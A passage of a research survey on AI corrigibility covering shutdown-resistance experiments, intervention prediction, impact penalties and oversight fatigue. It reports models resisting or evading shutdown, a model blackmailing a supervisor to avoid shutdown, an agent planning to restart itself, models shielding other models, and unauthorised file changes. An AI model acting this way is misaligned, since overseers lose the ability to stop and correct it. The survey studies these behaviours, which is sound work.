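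The ranking has to specify how much the agent should give up for a more reliable switch, which the 2015 paper left open. With a weight of 1,000 on reliability, the agent would give up 10 of its 100 points of filing to make the suspend command one percentage point more reliable. If the ranking is strict, the agent would abandon the whole job for any improvement in reliability it could detect. A smaller weight would prevent this, but then a valuable enough job could justify letting the link decay. The agent also needs a forecast again, because it can't protect the administrator's ability to stop it without predicting what would get in her way.

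## How well current systems predict and respond to intervention

Researchers have measured how well language models predict interventions, and also how the models respond when someone corrects them or orders them to stop.

### Predicting when a user will step in

Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, recorded 20 people each doing 20 web tasks with an AI agent in their browser. Ten tasks were the same for everyone, such as finding a round trip from Phoenix to Miami for at most $2,000, and participants chose the other ten. A user could pause the agent at any step, do part of the work, and either hand control back or keep it. On the shared tasks, the agent took 7.1 steps on average and the user 1.6. The researchers named the resulting collection of 400 tasks CowCorpus.

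People often stepped in to correct mistakes, such as when the agent chose a location filter before it finished searching for a product, or when it got stuck repeating an action. They also stepped in when the agent went against their preferences. Sometimes it had ignored a stated requirement, such as shoes under $100. Other times they had not stated the preference. For example, someone who asked for toothpaste might think of naming a brand only after seeing the agent choose a different one. People also took over work the agent could not do reliably, such as captchas and drop-down menus. Some stopped it before it had done anything wrong, because earlier errors had forced them to repeat the task.

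In the off-switch game, when a person stops the machine, it can infer that its action would have been bad for her. An agent can't infer this when a user takes over to solve a captcha, and the toothpaste buyer did not know her own preference until the agent went against it. A file agent that treated every interruption as evidence that its last action was bad would sometimes draw the wrong conclusion.

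Guo and colleagues also looked for different styles of supervision. For each user, they measured how often she stepped in, how many steps she took compared with the agent, how late in the task she took them, and how often she handed control back. A clustering algorithm then sorted the users into four groups:

- Hands-off users let the agent do almost everything.
- Takeover users stepped in seldom and late, and tended to finish the task themselves.
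- Hands-on users stepped in often, did a lot of the work, and regularly swapped control with the agent.
- Collaborative users stepped in earlier and more briefly, and consistently handed control back.

The researchers set the number of groups at four in advance and studied only 20 people, so the exact number of groups may not mean much. But an agent that ignored such differences between users would misread them. Silence from a collaborative user halfway through a task is fairly reassuring, while a takeover user may not have reached the point where she usually steps in.

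The next step was to train language models to predict interventions. Before each action, the model received the task history, the current web page and the action the agent was about to take, and predicted whether the user would step in. Training raised the accuracy of Gemma 27B from 23.9% to 85.3%, and that of a smaller model, LLaVA 8B, from 18.3% to 81.7%. The paper reports these gains as 61.4% and 63.4%, though they are percentage points.

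The gains look less impressive when compared with a program that always predicts "no intervention". Users intervened at only about one in seven of the test steps, so that program would also have been right 85.3% of the time. From the published scores, we can estimate how many of the 37 interventions in the test each model correctly predicted, and how often it predicted one that did not happen.

| Predictor | Interventions caught (of 37) | False alarms | Accuracy |
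|---|---|---|---|
| Always predicts "no intervention" | 0 | 0 | 85.3% |
| Always predicts an intervention | 37 | 214 | 14.7% |
| Gemma 27B before training | 34 | 188 | 23.9% |
| Gemma 27B after training | 8 | 8 | 85.3% |
| GPT-4o | 8 | 36 | 74.1% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12 | 55 | 68.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16 | 59 | 68.1% |

Before training, Gemma predicted an intervention at almost every step. After training, it rarely predicted one. Half of those predictions were correct, but it missed 29 of the 37 interventions. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught twice as many without any training on these users, but it also raised seven times as many false alarms. The researchers also scored the models on timing, penalizing false alarms more the further they were from the real intervention. The trained Gemma scored 0.303 out of 1 and Claude 4 Sonnet scored 0.293, but the difference is too small to mean much with only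 37 interventions. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

Guo and colleagues left hands-off users out of both training and testing because their tasks contained no interventions to predict. That is reasonable for a shopping assistant, but it excludes the kind of overseer who matters most for corrigibility. An administrator with 10,000 files to reorganise will let the agent run for days and may step in once, when something has gone badly wrong. The study does not show how many false alarms a model would raise for someone like her, or whether it would predict the one real intervention. A model could not learn much about hands-off users from their recordings either, because the recordings do not show what would have made them step in.

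Sparse data hurt predictions even among the users who remained. The researchers trained a separate version of LLaVA for each style. For hands-on and collaborative users, the version trained on their own group predicted best. For takeover users, the version trained on hands-on users did better than their own. Takeover users had intervened at only 11 of 131 steps, so their version had few interventions to learn from.

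To test whether prediction helps in practice, the researchers built a browser agent that asked users to step in only when the model predicted they were likely to want to. Four people from the original group and 12 newcomers tried it and answered six questions about matters such as effort, speed and their sense of control. Their ratings averaged 36.8% higher than those for the earlier agent. This evidence is preliminary because the researchers did not randomly assign people to the old or new agent, and the four who came back may have been the keenest. The study also did not include an agent that asked equally often but at random moments, so people may have liked the new agent because it interrupted them less, not because its interruptions were well timed.

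Higher ratings can also accompany weaker oversight. Suppose the file agent consulted the administrator only when it predicted that she would want to step in. If its forecasts were as good as the trained Gemma's, it would fail to consult her nearly four-fifths of the times she would have stepped in. Forecasts of this quality give an agent a reason to ask more questions, though asking has its own drawbacks. They don't justify removing chances to object.

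### When users change their minds

Even a perfect forecast of an intervention is of little use if the agent cannot change course when it comes. In *When Users Change Their Mind*, Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents can do this, using 165 tasks across five kinds of website, including a shop, a forum and a map. They had a language model split each task into an opening request and a later message, which together meant the same as the original task. The later message could add a requirement, correct a mistake or withdraw a restriction. Similarly, an administrator might tell the file agent to separate the contracts by year as well, that she meant clients and not departments, or that the file names no longer need dates.

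Each agent first worked from the opening request alone, so the researchers knew how many actions it would take. They then replayed the run, delivered the message 60% of the way through, and let the agent continue. An agent succeeded if it ended up with what the user finally wanted.

When the message added a requirement, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in 55% of the tasks, and the other five models succeeded in between 22% and 44%. All six models used the message, since agents that never received it did much worse. Without it, Opus would have succeeded in only 13% of the tasks. Most successes came within about ten actions of the message, and extra time helped little after that.

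Corrections mattered most. Without them, nearly every agent went on to do the wrong task, whereas Opus passed 50% within about 15 actions of receiving one. The gap was smaller when the user withdrew a restriction, probably because an agent that keeps following an unnecessary restriction can still produce an acceptable result.

Models took almost the same number of actions when a message added a requirement, but some wrote much more. Claude Haiku 4.5 produced 44% more text on average, and Opus 8% more. Haiku's increase was largest in tasks that it failed with or without the message, which means that much of the extra reasoning did not change the outcome.

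None of these messages was an order to stop, and an agent that accepted one could still finish a task, so it had no obvious reason to resist. A lack of skill better explains its failures. Zou and colleagues mainly compare agents that received the message with agents that did not, so it is unclear how often the same agents would have failed if they had known everything from the start. To the user, though, a failed update can look a lot like disobedience, because the agent carries on doing something else after she has told it what she wants.

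### Shutdown and unclear instructions

The same difficulty affects the best-known shutdown test, which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues (2026) ran at Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies risks from AI agents. By Thorstad's account, they gave thirteen models a list of maths problems, and each model ran a command to fetch one problem at a time. Partway through, a message warned the model that fetching the next problem would shut it down. A model counted as resisting if it still answered later problems. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

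Thorstad does not find this surprising, since the models had instructions to finish the problems and no reason to think that shutting down would do more than interrupt them. When the user's message also told them to allow the shutdown, resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted 67% of the time when told to shut down even if that interfered with the task, but only 2% of the time when told that this instruction took priority over every other.

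Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), of Google DeepMind, ran a similar test and concluded that it had been unclear to the models which of two conflicting instructions to follow. They told Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o4-mini that allowing the shutdown took priority, and that the way to allow it was to keep asking for the next problem. All three then complied every time, even when told that a newer model would replace them.

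The explanation of how to comply mattered because Gemini had sometimes tried to accept the shutdown by doing nothing, which this version of the test counted as a failure. After an ordinary instruction to allow shutdown, Gemini still failed to do so at once in 16% of runs. In most of those runs, its written reasoning included speculation that getting past the shutdown was the real puzzle. An agent that reasons like this has a false belief about what its overseers want.

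BlueDot, which ran a programme of short AI safety projects, published a small replication that supports the main result. o4-mini resisted shutdown in about 15 of 100 runs with an ordinary instruction to allow it, and in none with the clarified instructions. Zero in 100 runs is still compatible with a true resistance rate of up to about 3%.

Thorstad accepts that some current models resist shutdown in some situations, but sees little in these results to suggest that future systems would do so when a catastrophe was at stake. The results come from one study of one task, in which the models that resisted shutdown did so to answer a few more maths problems, which harms nobody. He adds that the resistance came largely from Grok 4, and that clearer instructions could weaken the results further.

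Thorstad is somewhat too generous to the other models in his remark about Grok 4. The instruction to allow shutdown worked less well in the system prompt, where developers put standing instructions, than in the user's message. According to BlueDot, Schlatter and colleagues found that o4-mini resisted shutdown 23% of the time when the instruction was in the system prompt. Rajamanoharan and Nanda did not test Grok 4, so their result leaves out the model that had resisted most. But Thorstad is right that a model's behaviour during a harmless maths quiz is little evidence of how it would respond to a request to stop doing serious damage.

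The title of Schlatter and colleagues' paper, *Incomplete tasks induce shutdown resistance in some frontier LLMs*, attributes the resistance to unfinished work. They had not claimed that the models wanted to survive, which was the explanation Rajamanoharan and Nanda most wanted to rule out. Palisade Research likewise describes the experiment as a test of whether models would resist shutdown to keep pursuing their goals. It suspects that current training methods produce models that "go hard" at tasks and are therefore more difficult to interrupt. The organisation acknowledges that most experiments of this kind show that a behaviour can occur but reveal much less about when or why it does.

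### Requests to stop in the middle of real work

ShutdownMod, the October 2026 test by Biyani and colleagues, covers many more situations. The researchers took recordings of agents working on 150 software tasks and cut each one off at ten points. At each point they inserted one of six requests, such as a plain order to stop, notice of an emergency elsewhere, or a warning that the budget was nearly spent, and recorded what the model did next. They ran 63,000 tests across seven models. The model could stop, postpone the shutdown, refuse it, or first use a tool to check the signature on the request.

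Overall, models failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on a standard set of programming problems, 3.6% on command-line tasks and 1.4% in replays of real development sessions. In a smaller set of earlier runs, the models could not check the sender. The table compares the failure rates.

| Model | Command-line tasks, no check available | Command-line tasks, with check | Real development sessions, with check |
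|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 47.5% | 11.7% | 6.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 29.1% | 3.9% | 1.8% |
| Fable 5 | 23.0% | 0.0% | 0% |
| Grok 4.6 | 7.3% | 0.4% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 6.7% | 8.5% | 1.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.0% | 1.1% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 3.7% | 0.3% | 0% |

With a signature tool for checking requests, Fable 5 went from failing almost a quarter of the time to never failing, which suggests that most of its earlier failures came from uncertainty about who sent the request. But the models were also told that there was a trusted operator, and every request included a reminder that they could check it, so some of the improvement may have come from drawing their attention to the request. In the runs without a check, 77% of the failures were silent, meaning that the model continued its task without refusing or postponing the shutdown.

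ShutdownMod makes up for one weakness of the maths test, which looks like a test. Biyani and colleagues asked two other language models to estimate how likely each transcript was to come from an evaluation. The two models' average estimate was 95% or more for both sets of benchmark tasks, but 79% for the real development sessions, about the same as for transcripts of ordinary use. Models still failed to comply in some of the development sessions, so suspecting that the shutdown was a puzzle probably doesn't explain every failure.

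The test records only how a model responds to a request already made. The replay did not carry out the commands a model proposed, and a reply agreeing to stop did not have to lead to a lasting shutdown. Biyani and colleagues point out that an agent that manipulated its operator into never asking it to stop would get a perfect score. Schlatter and colleagues examined some of what this test misses, because their models could interfere with the shutdown mechanism itself.

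The low rates for GPT-5.6-Sol and Fable 5 are encouraging, but they may not carry over to later models or other kinds of work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers GPT-5.6-Sol's successor, warns that finding no failures in its alignment tests does not establish that the model is reliable in every setting. According to 环球网's *OpenAI曝出内部测试异常* (2026), a Chinese news report, OpenAI disclosed that a model acting as a research assistant in its internal tests had planned to restart itself after learning that it would be shut down. A single case cannot show how common this behaviour is.

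### Misunderstanding or a motive to continue

An agent that does not stop when asked may have misunderstood its overseers, or it may have understood them and carried on because its goals favoured continuing. An administrator would want to know which, because she could deal with a misunderstanding through clearer instructions or signed requests, but if the agent's goals are the cause, she may need an agent with different training.

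Most of the models became more compliant once they could check who was asking, as expected of agents that doubt the source of a request. Doubt was also the most common reason models gave for failing to stop on command-line tasks, at 39% of failures. Most of these cases came from Qwen, which seldom used the signature check available to it. Its failure rate fell from 21.6% for requests near the start of a recording to 2.9% for those near the end, as it expressed suspicion less often. Doubt alone does not explain why Qwen skipped the check, because an agent that is unsure about a request but ready to obey a genuine one has good reason to verify it.

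Other failures came from misreading the request or the options. In the real development sessions, 18.5% of the failures the researchers classified were replies that agreed to stop but chose the option to postpone. Some of the failures that followed a confirmed signature may therefore have been mistakes rather than refusals. When Kimi K3 was ordered to stop because the budget was running out, it treated the order as a deadline and wrote, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". Outside such tests, OpenAI reported in October 2026 that some of its agents had read routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring.

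Several results point to unfinished work as a cause. In a quarter of the failures in real development sessions, the model wrote that its task came first. On the standard programming problems, the failure rate rose from 0.3% for requests near the start to 1.2% for those near the end, and DeepSeek's rose from 1.6% to 6.1%. In all three sets of tasks, models complied most readily when told that the requesting team had cancelled the task and would not use the work, which leaves little reason to finish it. When Rajamanoharan and Nanda asked their three models to shut down after the models had submitted their answers, all three complied every time. On command-line tasks, however, failures were most common in the middle and became rarer towards the end.

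Thornley's theorem applies to any agent that prefers its shutdown button to stay unpressed, whatever the reason, so a wish to finish the job would be enough to cause trouble. But some experiments suggest motives that have little to do with a task. In a 2025 study by Aengus Lynch and colleagues that Thorstad describes, Claude 4 learned from fictional e-mails that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. Most of the models in that study resorted to blackmail even when they had no explicit goal. The researchers could not tell how much of this behaviour came from a desire for self-preservation, poor reasoning about what was good for the company, or suspicion of the set-up.

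Fortune (2026) reports on University of California research in which models acted to keep other models running. A goal of finishing their own tasks does not obviously explain this behavior. The researchers suggest that the models may have learned from human writing to protect others, or that they may avoid whatever looks like harm to another agent.

These explanations are hard to tell apart partly because models do not reliably explain their behaviour. On the standard programming problems, they gave no reason for 52% of their failures, and the reasons they did give may not be the real ones. Palisade Research argues that behaviour is also becoming a poorer guide to motives, since a more capable model may behave well only because it detects that it is being tested. Theory-of-mind tests could show whether a model can work out what an overseer intends, but not whether it would act on that understanding.

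Some evidence suggests that a model's stated reasoning can be informative. Anthropic found that the written reasoning of its model Claude Opus 4.8 was a good reflection of what the model then did. The same model generally endorsed its constitution, Anthropic's document on how it should behave, but had some reservations about the section on corrigibility. Having reservations is not the same as resisting, and clearer wording would not necessarily remove them.

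The effect of clearer instructions, which is the main evidence for misunderstanding, fits both explanations. Clear instructions can tell a model about user priorities it did not know, but they can also outweigh its motive to continue without removing that motive. The file agent described earlier values finishing its job at 100. Leaving its log alone gave it a 70% chance of finishing, which was worth 70. Rewording the log to avoid suspension raised the chance to 95% at a fixed loss of 5, which was worth 90. If a firm instruction not to interfere lowers the value of rewording by 30, to 60, the agent leaves the log alone and looks obedient. But if finishing the job were worth 300, leaving the log alone would be worth 0.7 × 300 = 210 and rewording it 0.95 × 300 − 5 − 30 = 250, so the agent would interfere again.

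An agent that had only been confused about priorities would keep complying with clear instructions however valuable the task became. Researchers could test this by keeping the instructions clear and raising the stakes of the task. The BlueDot replication suggests an experiment of this kind as a next step, along with making the shutdown look like a system fault and having users encourage the model to save its work.

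## The costs an agent's actions impose on its overseers

An agent that cannot predict when its overseer will step in has a reason to ask her more questions, but every question takes some of her time. An agent can use up other things too. When the file agent permanently deletes a folder, the staff lose the files and whatever they might have done with them. Disk space used for one job is not available for another. Reversible mistakes still take work to undo. The administrator also has to monitor the agent, even in a week when nothing goes wrong.

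All these costs affect how well she can correct the agent. If it has deleted the contracts, new instructions won't bring them back. If it has filled the backup disk, she may have nowhere to restore old versions. If a bad filing scheme would take three days to undo, she may decide to live with it. And she can't correct a mistake she was too busy or tired to notice.

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested eleven leading models on 201 office tasks and found that they made unauthorised changes in 15.2% of runs. The rate was highest when the instructions were ambiguous, but it was still 8.4% when the instructions were clear and the trap lay in the structure of the task. Because the test included traps, we can't infer from it how often this happens in an ordinary office. But the rate was 12.8% even among runs where the model did what the user had asked, so a finished task is weak evidence that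 nothing else has changed.

### Cora and Prince

Max Harms proposed making corrigibility an AI's only goal and explained the idea through short stories about Cora, an imaginary servant with that goal, and her overseer, Prince. In one story, Cora finds a candle burning in an empty room and doesn't know whether Prince wants it lit. She blows it out because he can relight it if she is wrong, whereas nobody could recover the wax if she left it burning by mistake. She then tells him, in case he had an urgent reason for keeping it lit.

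When Cora borrows a dictionary to learn English, she puts it back exactly where she found it. She isn't sure that its location affects Prince's ability to correct her, but a missing book might cause trouble she cannot foresee. Studying uses energy that Prince might need for correcting her, but once she knows English, he can correct her in words. She therefore studies only when there is energy to spare, and later offers to do her best to forget the language if Prince thinks learning it was a mistake.

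Prince eventually complains that Cora bothers him with trivial things, such as the candle. She worries that if she simply goes quiet, he may miss something he would want to correct. She asks him for a few minutes to find out how quiet he wants her to be, and waits half an hour because he is busy. They then agree on what she should report at once, what can wait for a convenient moment and what she should only write in her journal. They also set a date to check whether she has become too quiet.

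Cora values Prince's attention because he needs it to correct her, and Harms presents two of the resulting behaviors as drawbacks of the design. In another story, she follows him around while he is trying to relax, and leaves only when he explains that rest will help him correct her well. She also discovers a cheap treatment for stomach ulcers but doesn't tell him, because the gain in his power to correct her wouldn't justify the attention it would take. A file agent like Cora would protect the backups without being told, but it might ruin a colleague's weekend if doing so didn't affect anyone's control over it.

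### Measuring impact without modelling people

Cora has a detailed model of Prince. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, tried to limit the damage an agent does without giving it any model of people. Their method penalises the agent for changing what it could achieve if it had other goals. Its designers choose some auxiliary goals, which may be random, and the agent works out how each action would affect its ability to pursue them:

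Penalty(s, a) = Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ · Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s)

Here Q_i(s, a) is how well the agent could do at auxiliary goal i if it took action a in situation s and then pursued that goal as well as possible. The symbol ∅ stands for doing nothing, R is the reward for the agent's real task, and λ sets the penalty's weight. Scale is the sum of the values Q_i(s, ∅), so the penalty measures a proportional change.

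Suppose the file agent has three auxiliary goals and could score 10 on each if it did nothing now. Deleting an old folder is worth 30 to its task but would cut the three scores to 4, 0 and 6. Archiving it is worth 20 and would cut one score from 10 to 9. With λ = 60, deleting is worth 30 − 60 × 20/30 = −10 and archiving is worth 20 − 60 × 1/30 = 18, so the agent archives the folder.

Random goals can help an agent avoid side effects because very different goals often depend on the same things. In a factory, for example, breaking an expensive machine makes it harder to make almost any product. Five random goals were enough in the experiments, but if the abilities to achieve different goals were unrelated, designers would have to draw an enormous number before one happened to resemble "avoid side effects".

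The penalty counts gains in ability as well as losses so that it discourages the agent from preventing its own shutdown. If doing nothing would lead to shutdown, disabling the off-switch greatly increases what the agent can achieve, and a penalty on losses alone would not count that increase.

Turner and colleagues tested this in a small grid world where the agent was shut down unless it disabled its off-switch within two steps. It could reach its goal only by disabling the switch, so the best result was to leave the switch alone and fail the task. Four other grids tested whether the agent would push a crate irreversibly into a corner, bump into a person, rescue a vase and then put it back in danger, or block a pallet on its way to someone.

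| Agent | Left the off-switch alone | Other tests failed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learner, no penalty | No | Crate, person |
| Full method, with planning | Yes | None |
| Penalty on losses only | No | None |
| Full penalty, without planning | No | None |
| Comparison with the starting situation | No | Pallet |
| Comparison with never having acted | Yes | Vase |

The agent without planning failed because it looked only one step ahead. If it does nothing now, it can still disable the switch on its next move, so waiting seems to set it back by only one step. If its only auxiliary goal is to stay switched on, the penalty for disabling the switch is therefore 1, but it would be 250 if the agent compared disabling the switch with actually being shut down. The successful agents considered longer stretches of doing nothing and had perfect models of their small worlds. The method needs no model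 of what people want, but it needs an accurate forecast of shutdown to protect the off-switch.

It also depends on λ. In an earlier example, the file agent gained 20 by rewording its log, which raised its chance of staying active from 70% to 95%. That increases its abilities by about 36%, so with λ = 60 the penalty is about 21, which is more than the gain, and the agent leaves the log alone. If the job were worth 300 instead of 100, the agent would gain 70 by rewording the log and the penalty would still be about 21, so it would reword the log. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) notes that the original method offers no principled way to choose λ and proposes adjusting it as mistakes occur.

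*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) extended the method to SafeLife, a game with randomly generated levels in which a small disturbance can spread chaotically. One auxiliary goal was enough to make the agent more careful. But the method still measures what the agent can do, which may differ from what people can do. Suppose the file agent renames all 10,000 files with codes and remembers which is which. The penalty is close to zero because the agent can find every document as easily as before, but the staff can't find anything.

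### Counting what other people can still do

Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, designed agents that take account of how well others will do afterwards. In the basic version, the agent receives its ordinary reward r₁ until it finishes its task. Its reward for the final step is

α₁ · r₁ + γ · α₂ · Σ P(V) · V(s′)

V(s′) is how well someone else can expect to do in the situation s′ that the agent leaves behind. The agent doesn't know exactly who will come next or what they will want, so it averages over the possibilities, weighting each by its probability P(V). The "caring coefficients" α₁ and α₂ set how much weight the agent gives to itself and to others, and γ discounts future rewards.

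In a related experiment, two agents each have to make a box in a workshop with only one key. If the first agent cares only about itself, it leaves with the key and scores −24, while the other agent can't finish and scores −123. Returning the key lowers the first agent's score by 1 and raises the other's by 90, so the first agent returns it if it gives the other's reward more than one-ninetieth of the weight it gives its own. If it gives the other's reward more weight than its own, it lets the other agent use the key first, which helps the other but leaves their combined score the same.

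An agent that cares more about others can leave some of them worse off. In another example, one agent has a garden on the shortest path to the exit and hates people walking through it. An agent that cares about this a little walks around the garden, but one that cares a lot builds a fence at a cost of 50, which forces a third agent to take the long way too.

The designers also have to decide what counts as considerate. For example, when several agents take turns playing with a doll, the first must choose where to leave it. If it considers the average effect on the others, it leaves the doll close to most of them. If it considers the worst case, it leaves the doll closer to the agent furthest away. If it is penalized for harm but not rewarded for improvements, it leaves the doll where it was, because moving it would make things worse for one of the others.

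A considerate file agent would see that giving all the files coded names worsens the staff's prospects. But it has to know what the staff can do and what they want, and Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues do not address how an agent would learn this. They also warn that rewards for different people may not be on the same scale, and that an agent that counts harm only at the end of its task may have a reason never to finish.

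The objective also gives no special protection to the administrator's power to stop the agent. If the agent believes the staff will be better off while it keeps running, suspension lowers both parts of its reward. The penalty on changes in the agent's own abilities would instead discourage it from avoiding suspension, because avoiding suspension would increase those abilities.

### Asking or acting

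The agent can often avoid a mistake by asking. Suppose the file agent wants to delete a folder that looks unused. There is a 2% chance that somebody needs the folder, and deleting it would then cause a loss of 5,000. Answering a question takes time and attention worth 20 to the administrator. If she always knows the answer, asking prevents an expected loss of 0.02 × 5,000 = 100, which is more than the 20 it takes to answer, so the agent should ask.

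If anyone who needs the folder can instead get it back for 50, the expected loss is 0.02 × 50 = 1, which is much less than the 20 for a question, so the agent should go ahead. In general, it should ask when p × L > c, where p is the chance of a mistake, L is the loss from a mistake and c is the cost of asking. The threshold for asking is a 0.4% chance of a mistake for a permanent deletion and a 40% chance for one that somebody can undo for 50. An agent that knows which of its actions are reversible can therefore work with a much rougher idea of what the administrator wants.

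But people can undo a deletion only if they notice it in time. If the chance that nobody does is q, the expected loss is 0.02 × (50(1 − q) + 5,000q). This exceeds 20 when q is above about 19%, and the agent should then ask. It should also check that the undo works, since a deletion is permanent if the backup has failed.

Harms would want an agent to avoid causing irreversible harm that its overseer has not accepted, even when the expected value of acting is positive. He imagines an action that is worth +100 to the overseer if it goes well, but has a 40% chance of an irreversible mistake worth −100. The agent has no time to ask. The expected value is +20, so an agent that only served her preferences might go ahead. In his view, a corrigible agent would do nothing unless she had already ordered the action and understood the risk.

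### A game of asking and checking

*The Oversight Game*, an earlier paper by Overman and Bayati, extends the choice between asking and acting to many steps. At each step, an existing AI system proposes an action. A control layer, the AI player in the game, chooses whether to play (go ahead) or ask, and the person simultaneously chooses whether to trust or oversee it. If the AI asks and the person oversees, she can replace the action or shut the system down. Otherwise, the proposed action goes ahead. She cannot override an AI that plays, because the game is meant to show what would lead an AI to ask voluntarily.

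The main result is a guarantee about independence. If the AI gains by switching from asking to playing in some situation, the person is no worse off. The guarantee has two conditions. One is that the game is a Markov potential game, in which each player's value has a shared part Φ and a part that the player's own choices cannot affect:

V_AI = Φ + U_AI(the person's strategy)

V_H = Φ + U_H(the AI's strategy)

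When the AI switches from asking to playing, U_AI stays the same, so the AI can gain only if Φ rises. The person shares that rise, but she could still lose overall if U_H fell, since U_H depends on what the AI does. The other condition, which the paper calls the ask-burden assumption, is that U_H does not fall when the AI asks less.

Designers can satisfy both conditions by giving the AI and the person the same reward, with a large penalty for unsafe actions and small penalties for asking and overseeing. The guarantee is then close to trivial, because anything that benefits one player benefits the other equally. The hard part is making sure the reward includes everything the person cares about, and somebody still has to specify which actions are unsafe.

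The ask-burden assumption may also fail in practice. An administrator who answers a question about the payroll folder learns what the agent is doing there, and that knowledge may later help her spot a problem. If Φ omits some of the benefit she gets from being asked, an agent that gains by asking less could leave her worse off.

The paper gives a weaker guarantee for players whose rewards differ slightly. If each player's private reward is at most κ per step and the discount factor is γ, an AI that gains by asking less can lower the person's value by at most 4κ/(1 − γ). With κ = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, that limit is 40, which is close to the penalty of 50 for an unsafe action in the paper's first experiment. Even small differences in reward can therefore make the guarantee weak.

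That experiment used a grid world in which an agent had learned an efficient route before lava appeared on it. The simulated person could recognise danger but did not know the way to the goal, so she chose safe moves at random. After training, the pair avoided the lava and still reached the goal, and each intervened about 28% of the time. In a second experiment, two copies of a language model played the AI and the person in tasks with tools such as e-mail and smart locks. The AI learned to ask at 99.4% of the risky points and 3.9% of the safe ones.

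These results show that a pair of learners can discover where oversight is useful when someone has already encoded the dangers in their rewards. But the human overseer was simulated, and each question carried the same small penalty whether it was the first or the hundredth, so the results don't account for a person growing tired of being asked.

### How questions wear down attention

Suppose the file agent has 100 folders to delete permanently. Deletion has a 2% chance of causing a loss of 5,000 for ten of them, and a 0.5% chance for the other ninety. The expected loss is 100 for each of the ten and 25 for each of the others. Each question counts as a loss of 20, so under the simple rule the agent should ask about all 100. The table shows what happens if the administrator catches 90% of harmful deletions when she gets only a few questions, but half of them when she gets many.

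| What the agent asks about | Harmful deletions she catches | Expected loss from deletions | Cost of questions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | 3,250 | 0 | 3,250 |
| The ten riskiest folders | 90% of those ten | 2,350 | 200 | 2,550 |
| Every folder, if her attention holds | 90% | 325 | 2,000 | 2,325 |
| Every folder, if her attention drops | 50% | 1,625 | 2,000 | 3,625 |

Asking about everything is best if her attention holds, but worse than asking about nothing if it drops to 50%. Even a drop from 90% to 83% makes the ten questions the better choice. An agent that considers each question separately will miss this because it ignores how each question affects her answers to the others.

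The numbers in the table are invented, but people do seem to pay less attention as questions pile up. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of its permission requests. That alone doesn't show carelessness, because most of the requests probably concern safe, routine commands. Anthropic also tested how well people catch dangerous commands. According to Hyrax, a software vendor that reported the results, testers stopped only 143 of 1,053, or 13.6%. They stopped about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

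An automatic classifier stopped 89% of the same commands, and its rate did not fall over the session, which suggests that the later commands were not simply harder to recognise. Anthropic had an interest in the outcome, since it published the comparison to explain why it was making automatic review the default for most subscribers. People guarding their own files might also be more careful than testers. Even so, the gap is very large.

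At these rates, it would not be worth asking the administrator about the permanent deletion in the earlier example. The question costs 20 and the expected loss is 100, so she would have to catch at least 20% of harmful deletions to justify asking. But her inattention doesn't make the deletion safe. If deleting the folder is worth less than 100 to her, the agent should leave it alone or move it somewhere people can easily recover it.

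In the off-switch game, a machine stops deferring to a person who makes too many mistakes. An agent that asks its overseer too many questions can cause those mistakes, then correctly conclude that her answers are unreliable and stop asking. She would lose control of the agent even though it never deceived her and estimated her error rate accurately.

People also respond by turning off approval requests altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that the user's review played a part in 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the approval request did not give the user enough information. For example, a user who approves a command to run a set-up script also approves any code hidden in the script.

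People who turn on automatic approval can still be supervising the agent. The Decoder reports that, in a study by Anthropic, new users of Claude Code used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. According to Blockchain News, the figure is above 40% for users with 750 sessions, but these users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They may have switched from approving each step to watching and stepping in, or people who stay for 750 sessions may have supervised differently from the start.

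An agent could easily mistake repeated approvals for growing trust. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) found that software workers who keep approving requests may be tired or in a hurry. Refusals can also be ambiguous. When a user denies permission for one command, agents tend to look for another way to do the same thing. That helps if she objected only to the command, but feels like overreach if she objected to the agent's goal.

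Watching an agent takes attention even when the agent asks no questions. In *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 people who used agents every day. Ten often watched the agent work to catch errors, and one had stopped a run after seeing it look in the wrong folder. But they mostly found the agent's record of its work hard to follow, and watching often felt like a waste of time. Eleven also switched to other work while they waited, and some then found it hard to return.

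The researchers built a side panel that pointed out decisions the agent had made without being asked to. In a test with 16 people, users felt more involved and noticed gaps in their own instructions, but also reported more mental effort. Giving overseers more information can therefore burden them. The file agent's log could describe all 10,000 moves accurately and still be too long for the administrator to use.

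An agent can take up less of its overseer's attention by asking for approval of a whole plan instead of each step. Hyrax reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual requests, and concludes that they read plans more carefully. Users may also reject plans more often because plans contain more to disagree with. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that each request should show whether the user could recover from the action. The administrator would need to know this to decide how closely to look.

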